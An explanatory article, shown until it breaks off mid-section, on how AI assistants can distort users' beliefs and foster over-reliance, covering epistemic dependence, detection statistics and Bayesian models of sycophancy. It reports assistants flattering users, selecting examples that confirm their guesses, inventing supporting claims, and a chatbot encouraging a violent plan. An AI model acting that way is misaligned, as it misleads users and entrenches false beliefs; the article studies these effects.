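# Noticing When an AI Assistant Distorts One's Beliefs, and the Risks of Over-Reliance

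## What over-reliance and distorted belief mean, and what a user would have to notice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are conversational and writing tools built on large language models, which are trained to produce text. People ask them for facts, advice and wording. Hundreds of millions of people use them for writing alone, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). An assistant that is wrong, one-sided or too agreeable can change what its users believe without their knowing it. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science have asked whether users can tell when this happens, and whether relying on an assistant weakens their ability to check what it tells them.

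Take someone writing an opinion piece for a local newspaper on whether the town should close its high street to cars. She starts out undecided. As she types, a writing assistant offers ways to finish her sentences, and most of its suggestions favour closing the street. One of them includes a figure: trade in a neighbouring town rose 40% after a similar closure. The true figure was 4%. She keeps the sentence, finishes the piece and now supports the closure. She might have noticed any of four things:

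- that a statement is wrong (the 40% should be 4%);
- that the source is slanted, meaning that its suggestions lean systematically toward one side;
- that her own view has moved since she sat down;
- that the assistant moved it, and not her own reflection or an article she read last week.

Each of these can happen without the others. She could catch the false figure and take it for a slip, without suspecting that the assistant favors one side. The suggestions could all be true and still be slanted, if the assistant never mentioned the towns where trade fell. She could also know that she changed her mind and credit her own good sense for it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) found that people writing with AI felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Editing gives a writer control over the sentences, but much less over which ideas came up in the first place.

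Experiments seldom test all four. Those that plant wrong answers in an assistant's advice test whether people catch a false statement, but provide little evidence about whether people recognise a slant. A survey of attitudes before and after a task can show that participants' views changed, but the participants may not have noticed the change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked separately whether the suggestions were balanced and whether the assistant had changed the writer's argument, because a person can get one right and the other wrong.

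People who notice an unwanted influence on their judgement may still fail to correct for it. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed the older research in 1994, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010). In some studies, people who became aware of such an influence removed it completely. In others they corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who realised that kindness was on their minds for some arbitrary reason overcorrected, rating a stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have. People using AI writing tools may also notice an influence and not mind enough to act. The writers whom Röttger and colleagues studied objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of those changes.

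### When a change of mind is a distortion

A belief distortion is a change in belief, or in confidence, that the evidence does not warrant. The writer's change of mind is not in itself a problem, because a good source should change minds. Someone who consulted an accurate encyclopaedia for a year without revising a single belief would be using it badly. The definition includes confidence because a person can hold the same opinion throughout a conversation and still become far surer of it without learning anything relevant.

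*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment with 2,144 people in the United States, shows that being persuaded is not the same as having one's beliefs distorted. Each participant held a view on some economic policy that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, and then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about it. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the consensus and to remain truthful. If the economists are right, participants who were persuaded ended up with more accurate beliefs. Some participants had first read a warning that the model's training data leaned toward the opposing political party. The warning made them harder to persuade, but it may also have kept some of them in error.

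Economic consensus at least gives researchers something to compare beliefs against. There is no agreed answer to whether a town should close its high street, so experimenters have to detect distortion another way, usually by random assignment. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person gets an assistant that favours closure or one that opposes it. The toss is not evidence about traffic or trade. If the two groups still end up with different average views, at least one group's view probably differs from the one it would have reached with the full evidence, though nobody can say which group's.

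There are two complications. First, each participant may have responded sensibly to the arguments they saw, in which case the fault lies in how the assistant selected those arguments, not in anyone's reasoning. Second, the evidence on some questions may permit a range of reasonable views, so a small gap between the groups proves less than it seems to.

### Dependence, reliance and their failures

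The writer could perhaps have checked the trade figure, but people often can't check what a source tells them. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when someone believes a claim because of a source whose reasons they cannot check themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a person who has no evidence for a claim but has good reason to think that someone else does. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example. He lacked the mathematics to read the work that supports the theory, and suspected that no amount of effort would enable him to read it. Dependence of this kind is ordinary and usually harmless, but when the source is wrong, the dependent person has little means of catching the error.

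Automation bias is the habit of favouring an automated aid's output over other available information, even when that information is correct. It can affect people who are able to check. For example, someone types a rare word correctly, sees the spell-checker underline it in red, and accepts the wrong replacement without opening a dictionary. The same habit can lead a writer to miss a real misspelling because the program did not underline it.

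Such habits can lead to over-reliance, which means following an assistant where one should not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Their examples include a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to spot it, and lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. Trust is a poor measure of this behaviour because, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting good advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

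Measuring over-reliance requires more than counting how often people agree with the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme in which participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice counts as over-reliance, while switching from a wrong answer to right advice counts as correct reliance. If the first answer already matched the advice, the method cannot show whether the participant relied on it. Few studies measure reliance this carefully. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and kept 22 papers out of 729 search results.

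Under this definition, a user can over-rely on an assistant in individual cases while following the most accurate policy available. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100, and its user, working alone, would be right 70 times. If the user cannot tell the good answers from the bad, the best policy is to accept them all. The user then gets 95 right but also accepts five wrong answers, including some on questions they would have got right alone, and those count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis do not consider such wholesale compliance appropriate, because the user isn't distinguishing good answers from bad. That is a fair description of the user's skill, but finding that people follow wrong advice does not show that they would do better by following less advice.

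Open-ended use is even harder to score because an assistant that helps with writing, for example, rarely gives one answer to accept or refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who agrees with an assistant's argument but rejects its recommendation, which the standard measures can't do well.

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can affect the user's confidence. It can arise in everyday tasks. In one of its two studies, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had people draft emails alone and then revise them with feedback from an AI persona. A sycophantic assistant shown a curt message to a colleague would praise its directness and leave the rudeness in. Users may find this bias hard to notice because it favors them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports experiments in which people frequently described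 sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If an assistant labels ten answers as 80% certain and eight of them are right, it is well calibrated on those ten. If only five are right, it is overconfident. A person is also poorly calibrated if they leave a flattering conversation 90% sure that a business plan will succeed when only a third of similar plans do, whether or not the assistant lied.

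### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose researchers give a slanted assistant to 100 people, ask afterwards whether it was slanted, and 30 say yes. The detection rate, the share of people exposed to a slant who report one, is 30%. By itself, this doesn't show that 30% of users can spot a slant, because some people might also say yes about an assistant with no slant. The share who do is the false-alarm rate, and measuring it takes a second group, here 100 users of a fair assistant. The numbers in this example are invented.

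| Invented result | Report slant, of 100 users of a slanted assistant | Report slant, of 100 users of a fair assistant | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ability to detect | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Some ability to detect | 30 | 5 | 1.1 |
| No ability, after a warning | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the top row, users say "slanted" equally often whether or not it is true. Half of the 60 people who reported a slant had used a fair assistant, so you can't tell from a report which assistant the person had, and the 30 who were right were right by luck. In the middle row the detection rate is the same 30%, but 30 of the 35 reports are correct. The bottom row shows how a warning might double the detection rate by making people more suspicious, without making them any better at telling the two assistants apart.

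The last column shows d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say "yes". It is calculated as d′ = Z(detection rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so equal rates always give zero. In a real experiment of this size, with 100 people in each group, chance could hide a true difference of ten percentage points.

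False alarms also occur with real users. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants reported biased suggestions from tools in which the researchers saw no evidence of bias. The researchers suspected that news coverage of AI bias had primed people to find it. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people with less trust in AI rated an automated fact-checker as more biased. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues has no false-alarm rate, because everyone who answered the question about balance had used a slanted assistant, and the comparison group wrote without one.

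Training studies face the same problem. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) taught people to recognise AI-generated images using 50 generated pictures and only 7 real ones, a mix that could have merely taught them to answer "AI" more often. But participants did get better at telling the images apart (d′ rose by 0.36), while their shift toward answering "AI" was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

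The same arithmetic applies to reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The user who accepts everything from the 95%-accurate assistant has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, which means they aren't distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A philosophical argument can show what checking a source would require, and whether someone who lacks the source's reasons could ever do it, but not how often people fail. Similarly, a mathematical model can show that even a perfectly rational person would drift toward a false belief under stated assumptions, so carelessness is not the only possible explanation. But the model can't show whether real users and assistants meet those assumptions.

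Controlled experiments with random assignment and a suitable comparison group can show that an assistant changed people's views and whether people could tell. These results describe groups, so they are limited as evidence of whether individuals know they were influenced. Suppose 45 of 100 users of a slanted assistant end up agreeing with its slant, compared with 35 of 100 people who had no assistant. The assistant changed the answers of roughly ten users in a hundred, perhaps more if some moved the other way. If 80 of the 100 users then deny that it influenced them, most of the 80 may be correct. To show that people are unaware of the influence, a study has to compare their denials with an estimate of whose views changed, which is much harder to get than an average.

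Records of real conversations show what assistants tell people and how people respond, on a larger scale than any experiment can. They rarely reveal what a user believed beforehand or would have come to believe anyway. A case report, such as an account of one person whose long exchanges with a chatbot ended in a fixed false belief, can establish that something happens but not how often, since nobody has counted the similar users to whom it did not happen. Studies that follow people for months can detect a loss of skill that a one-hour session would miss, although heavy users of AI may have differed from light users from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose different methods for different questions: planted errors to compare reliance with correctness, conversation logs to see how reliance builds from turn to turn, and long-term tracking where a question has no correct answer.

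Trials can show whether remedies such as a warning, a source link or a forced pause change what people do, provided the trials count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40%, and of right advice from 90% to 70%. The warning has made users more reluctant to accept advice in general, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

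## Philosophical arguments about depending on a source one cannot check

Philosophers were asking when it is reasonable to take someone's word long before AI assistants existed. Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is often reasonable even when a person cannot check what they are told, and that refusing would leave them with worse beliefs. Later writers asked how people choose whom to believe, and how well they choose. Most had human sources in mind, so it takes some work to see which of their arguments also apply to an AI assistant.

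### Why it can be rational to believe without the evidence

In Hardwig's formula for epistemic dependence, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some claim. B may know, for example, that A trained for years and that colleagues respect A's work. This is an odd reason to believe the claim, because learning about A does not strengthen the case for it. B may also trust C, who trusts A, but someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence itself.

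B could study the subject instead. Hardwig thought people could do this for some questions, but that anyone who tried to do it for all of them would end up with crude, untested beliefs. Even scientists have to rely on others. He described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper.

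One drawback of deferring to a doctor is that a patient who suspects incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. The patient can ask other doctors, but then depends on them. As an important exception, Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Discovering such a fault matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the expert's arguments themselves.

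An assistant's answer may have no one with evidence at the far end of Hardwig's chain. When the assistant correctly reports a clinical trial, the chain runs back through its training text to researchers who saw the patients. A court case it makes up has no such source, but may look equally credible. The user is in B's position either way, and their trust is reasonable only if they have grounds for thinking that the assistant's answers usually lead back to someone's evidence.

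### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made trust sound blind. A novice can't judge an expert's reasons, but may have separate reasons for thinking one expert better than another. Goldman's test case was a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no time, or no ability, to become an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

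- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- ratings by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- each expert's track record.

A novice can't assess most of an expert's premises, so they learn mainly from how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman gave much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because well-coached witnesses can give those too. Someone using an AI assistant usually hears no debate. They can ask for the opposing case, but then the same system has written both sides, and it writes smoothly whether or not it is right.

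Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing to what the guru said. He showed this with probabilities, which some invented numbers make easier to follow. Suppose expert X would assert a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's assertion multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, so a novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. If Y is equally reliable and works separately, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by four again, which brings the novice to about 94%. In general, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

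P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1 and the novice stays at 80%. The same happens if Y follows X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A friend who got the same answer from the same assistant is close to being one. An assistant from another company adds some evidence, but only to the extent that it tends to be right where the first is wrong, and both have probably learned from much of the same public text.

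Published test scores are something like credentials for AI assistants. They measure average performance on the test questions, so it is hard to tell from them how far to trust an answer about, for example, shop takings in one town.

Evidence of an expert's interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users know that a company sells the AI assistant, but they do not know which answers, if any, the company's interests have affected. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult would also have it. A bias shared by several assistants would be just as hard to detect by comparing their answers.

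Goldman thought that track records may be the best evidence of all. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A novice can tell, without learning astronomy, that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. A novice can also judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. Users can gather this kind of evidence about an assistant whenever its answers have visible results.

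### Do people screen what they are told?

Goldman asked what a careful novice could do, while Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) examined what people do without much thought. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, they proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they called epistemic vigilance, for screening what others tell them. They compared it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't expect collisions but casually watch everyone's path and pay more attention when someone is walking oddly.

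Some of this vigilance concerns whether the source knows what she is talking about and means well. The rest concerns the content. Understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing contradictions takes little extra effort. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is 22 will notice the conflict. They must then either trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

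People may check claims least when they care least about them, which might include a passing detail in a sentence that an assistant suggests. An older view held that people believe first and check afterwards. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as that Patrick is a good father, and participants no longer accepted them automatically.

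Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, later argued in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) that the screening works well. He reviewed evidence that people check messages against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and judge arguments critically. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. He also argued on evolutionary grounds that humans are unlikely to be strongly gullible, because people who accepted harmful messages too readily would have done badly. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, added that vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest.

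These arguments concern human speakers. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that AI assistants may bypass users' vigilance without deception. Their fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest are real, but users can't infer from these traits what they could infer from them in a person. This hypothesis still needs testing, and it fits some of these traits better than others.

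Buyers are wary of salespeople who earn a commission. An AI assistant earns none, and Maynard suggests that people may let their guard down because they see the exchange as help. The company behind the assistant does have interests, though they are rarely visible in an answer, and even a source with no motive to deceive can be wrong.

People who are unsure often pause or hedge, while a language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. A speaker's manner was never a good guide to lying, so losing it matters little for detecting lies. Sperber and colleagues note that even trained people detect lies poorly, and the New York Journal of Books' review of Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* quotes him as finding "no reliable behavioral cues to lying and deception". Honest hesitation is probably more useful, and users of an assistant lose that too, unless its written hedges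 match its accuracy.

**Inconsistency** remains the most usable of these cues. A user can compare an answer with what they know, or ask the question again in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. But the person writing about the high street knew nothing about trade in the neighbouring town, so the 40% figure didn't contradict anything she believed.

Assistants have reputations, but Sperber and colleagues warn that large-scale reputations often spread simply because they are already widespread. They were less worried about Google, since people started using it because it seemed to work and could still judge the pages it listed. An assistant that combines many pages into one answer gives its user less to judge.

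Maynard accepts that vigilance is partly learned, as people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. People may also learn when to distrust assistants, if the errors follow some pattern. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling whom to trust. By Harkness's explanation, people learn by trusting and sometimes finding out that they were wrong, so users learn nothing from an assistant's errors if they never discover them.

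### Judging a source by what it taught you

Most of these checks rely on the user's existing beliefs, some of which may have come from the assistant. Suppose someone who knows nothing about nutrition spends a year asking an assistant about it, then judges its new answers by whether they sound right. Scientists also use their own opinions to judge a colleague, but this works because they formed those opinions independently of that colleague. This user has become the reflector in Goldman's formula. They would agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right.

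The circularity also affects the standards a user applies. If the assistant taught the user which journals to trust and what a balanced article looks like, its slanted articles may look balanced. Judging the assistant by standards learned from it can still reveal contradictions, but not errors that are consistent with each other. The same problem arises with schools and textbooks. A medical student judges a textbook partly by medicine learned from it, until the student can see whether patients recover. The problem grows as more of a person's beliefs on a subject come from one source.

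*The seductions of clarity*, by Nguyen, argues that people often rely on a feeling to decide when to stop checking. Things we understand feel clear, so we take clarity as a sign that we have looked into a matter enough. This usually saves time, but someone who can make ideas feel clearer than they should can get others to stop before they find the flaws. Nguyen had hostile manipulators in mind. An assistant could have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it can produce a tidy explanation of almost anything, even when the evidence is messy. The argument doesn't show how often people stop too soon.

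In these cases the user takes on the assistant's errors, but Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, is concerned with errors that can start with the user. She argues that people can hallucinate *with* AI, when it affirms a false belief of theirs and builds on it. People usually picture AI producing a falsehood that a user then accepts, as the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* explains. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they think with. A notebook, for instance, can be part of how someone remembers. A chatbot can play that role too, but it also replies like a conversation partner.

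Her example is a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* reports that his companion on the chatbot app Replika had encouraged him. One case can't show what he would have done without it, but it illustrates how the usual check from other people can fail. A friend's agreement with such a plan seems to confirm it because the friend might have objected. A chatbot that goes along with whatever it hears only repeats the user's view, so its agreement is not evidence for that view.

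### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons for a belief once they decide that a source knows more than they do. Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let the authority's word replace their earlier reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls this view the "Preemption Thesis". McMyler explains in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski starts from cases in which someone trusts another person's way of reaching a belief more than their own. If they then mix their own reasons back in, they let the worse method interfere with the better one.

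Jennifer Lackey disagrees, arguing in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always replace their own reasons with the authority's nor always add the two together. She proposes treating experts as advisers instead. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she describes an expert who abuses the trust of those who defer. Followers who have set aside all their own reasons have little left to help them notice the abuse. Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's thesis, which allows people to disagree rationally with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and argues that this version doesn't leave them at the mercy of predatory authorities.

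A calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose again that an assistant is right 95% of the time and a user working alone would be right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the questions are yes-or-no, the user answers first, and their errors are independent.

| | Cases in 100 | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Chance the assistant is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees with it | 68 | 66.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
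| User disagrees with it | 32 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 89% |

Following Zagzebski's rule gives the user the better answer in both rows, because the assistant is usually right even when the user disagrees with it. But a user who discarded their own reasons would be 95% confident in every answer, which is too low for the first row and too high for the second. They would also lose a way to tell which answers most need checking, since the 32 disagreements contain 3.5 of the five expected errors. If a new version of the assistant were right only 60 times in 100, disagreements would rise from 32 to 46, which a user who still formed their own opinions could notice. These calculations assume that the user's errors are independent of the assistant's, so they don't apply to a user who learned the subject from the assistant.

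Recent papers on chatbots raise the more basic question of whether an assistant can be an authority at all. Schneider (2025) argues that large language models do not give their users justification for believing what they produce. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. If Schneider means that no amount of testing could justify relying on an assistant, that seems too strong. A thermometer has no reasons for its readings, but people can sensibly rely on one after comparing it with others. An untested assistant has not been checked in this way, and its accuracy, unlike a thermometer's, may vary from topic to topic.

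### Checks from outside the conversation

These arguments prove that a user can do only limited checking of an assistant using just its answers and beliefs learned from it. They don't rule out detecting its errors and slants through track records and independent sources.

A track record is easiest to build where results are plain, such as whether code runs or a tap stops dripping. Elsewhere, a user's own tally will overstate the assistant's accuracy because it leaves out every error the user missed. Testers who already know the answers can keep a more accurate record, although it may go out of date when the company changes the model. On questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether a town ought to close its high street, it may be impossible to keep a record.

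An independent source is one that reached its answer in a different way. The opinion writer would have found that the 40% was false by checking the neighbouring town's own trade figures. The slant would have been harder to find, because she would first have had to learn that trade fell in some towns. To find out whether her own view had changed, she would have needed a note of what she thought before she started writing.

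## Mathematical models of a rational person with a biased source

Mathematical models of sycophancy represent the user as a person who weighs evidence perfectly, and calculate how a biased source changes her beliefs. In two such models published in February 2026, this person can become nearly certain of something false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both models use Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to odds, as with the novice who heard from two experts. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim gives it odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

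new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose the opinion writer gives even odds to the claim that closing a high street hurts trade, and then hears that a shop failed after a neighbouring town closed its high street. If such news is twice as likely when closures hurt trade as when they don't, her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

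The likelihood ratio depends on how the evidence reached her. A ratio of two may be right if her informant picked a shop at random. But an informant who opposes the closure would probably have found a failed shop whether or not her hypothesis is true, so the ratio is close to one and her odds should hardly change. Someone who is mistaken about how a source picks its examples can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer.

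### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in how an assistant chooses examples. In their model, a user has seen a little data and tries to infer the pattern behind it. She picks a hypothesis, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores her hypothesis and gives her a random example from the real world, while a sycophantic one gives her an example drawn as if her hypothesis were true. In both cases, she assumes the example is a fair sample of the real world.

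In an illustration with invented numbers, there are two possible patterns, A and B, and the truth is B. Users start out 70% confident in A. Examples come in two types: type x makes up 80% of examples under A and 20% under B, and type y makes up the rest. By Bayes' rule, a user who sees an x becomes 90% confident in A, and one who sees a y drops to 37%.

1. The unbiased assistant draws from B, so 20% of users see an x and 80% see a y. Average confidence in A falls from 70% to 48% after one example. With more examples, everyone closes in on B.
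2. With the sycophantic assistant, 70% of users name A, and 80% of those get an x. The other 30% name B, and 20% of those get an x. Altogether 62% see an x and 38% see a y.
3. Average confidence in A is now 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 37%, which is 70% again.

The average stays put whatever the numbers. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h before the new example, and p(d|h) for the probability of an example d if h is true. Averaged over the examples that users receive, the new belief in h is:

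Σ_d [p(d|h) p(h) ÷ Σ_h′ p(d|h′) p(h′)] × [Σ_h* p(d|h*) p(h*)]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule, and its denominator is the probability the user assigned to seeing d. The second bracket is the probability that the assistant supplies d, given that users name each hypothesis h* with probability equal to their belief in it. The denominator and the second bracket are the same sum, so they cancel. That leaves Σ_d p(d|h) p(h), which equals p(h) because the probabilities of all possible examples given h add up to one.

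The cancellation also makes the sycophancy harder for users to notice. The assistant supplies each kind of example exactly as often as the user expected, so the examples look normal unless she compares them with what she told it.

Each user's confidence in A moves away from 70%. After one example, 62 in 100 users are more confident in A and 38 are less confident. As the examples accumulate, about 70 in 100 become nearly certain of A and the other 30 nearly certain of B. The split would be the same if A were true. The users have become more confident, but as a group they are no closer to the right answer.

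### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 online participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, then asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed again in two more rounds, each time after seeing a new triple from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Every triple in the scripted conditions fit the true rule, so the assistant did not need to give false information.

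The researchers assigned participants to one of five versions of the assistant. Four of them compare as follows.

| Version of the assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even triples from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Triples chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Triples chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, free to choose triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

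The remaining version had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which triples to use, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

People who do this puzzle tend to guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". If the assistant picked the triple at random, a participant with that guess who then sees 8-10-12 has good reason to feel surer, because only eight of the 1,000 possible triples of even numbers up to 20 go up by two. A random triple such as 14-2-8 would have refuted the guess.

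Users of the default assistant became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Most users who saw random triples were also wrong, but they had largely stopped believing their answers, so their confidence was better calibrated.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. In the planned comparison, between the confirming and contradicting versions, the difference in discovery could easily be chance. The comparison between random triples and the default assistant was exploratory, though the gap of 23.6 percentage points is large (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). People also dropped out unevenly, with 16% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, against 2% of the confirming group. If everyone who left would not have made the discovery, the random group's discovery rate would be nearer 25%, still about four times the default group's.

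The contradicting version's weak results fit the model, because an assistant that always contradicts also chooses its examples based on the user's guess and so does not provide a fair sample. Every version was probably more influential because these participants had no source except the assistant, whereas Wason's participants proposed their own triples and learned whether they fitted the rule.

### An assistant that chooses which fact to mention

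The second model concerns delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and assistant reinforce a false belief until the user is nearly certain of it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the model with a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

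1. The user voices an opinion, again with a probability equal to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The assistant looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The assistant replies with one claim. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim will most raise her belief in the opinion she just voiced, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
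4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The assistant has no view of its own to promote. It only fits each reply to the user's latest opinion.

The first case is a trusting user, who assumes that π is zero. She reasons that a reply suggesting danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each such reply therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by the likelihood ratio, 1.5, and each reply suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. The combined effect of the replies depends only on the difference between the number suggesting danger and the number suggesting safety.

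| Net replies suggesting danger | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates and counted how often the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false claim. With an impartial assistant, this happened by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. With an assistant that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of them, because the replies carried no information and the user's first opinions determined what she came to believe. Even a 10% rate measurably raised the risk. The researchers also tested an assistant that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Users became this confident in the false claim less often at every rate, so the harm comes partly from the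 assistant's feedback on the user's opinions as well as from the false claims themselves.

A ban on inventions reduced the risk for trusting users without removing it. An assistant limited to true facts can still choose the more agreeable of the two. The model's numbers give the share of replies that suggest danger:

| Assistant | When the user says "dangerous" | When the user says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
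| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

The figure is 64% because the assistant can support the false opinion unless both facts point toward safety, which has a probability of 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%. Most facts favour safety, but a user who believes in the danger mostly hears true facts that point toward danger.

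An assistant can keep such a user in error if its replies support her false opinion more often than not. If she voices that opinion every time, this happens once the assistant's level of sycophancy, π, passes 17% for an assistant that makes things up, or 42% for one that does not. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that real assistants are at 50–70%, based on a 2025 study of several models. But Batista and Griffiths report that, in the same study, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after users disagreed in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures π directly, so it is hard to say which side of these thresholds a given assistant falls on.

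### A user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then modeled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies, but not the rate, π. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and works out π and the truth about vaccines together as the conversation goes on.

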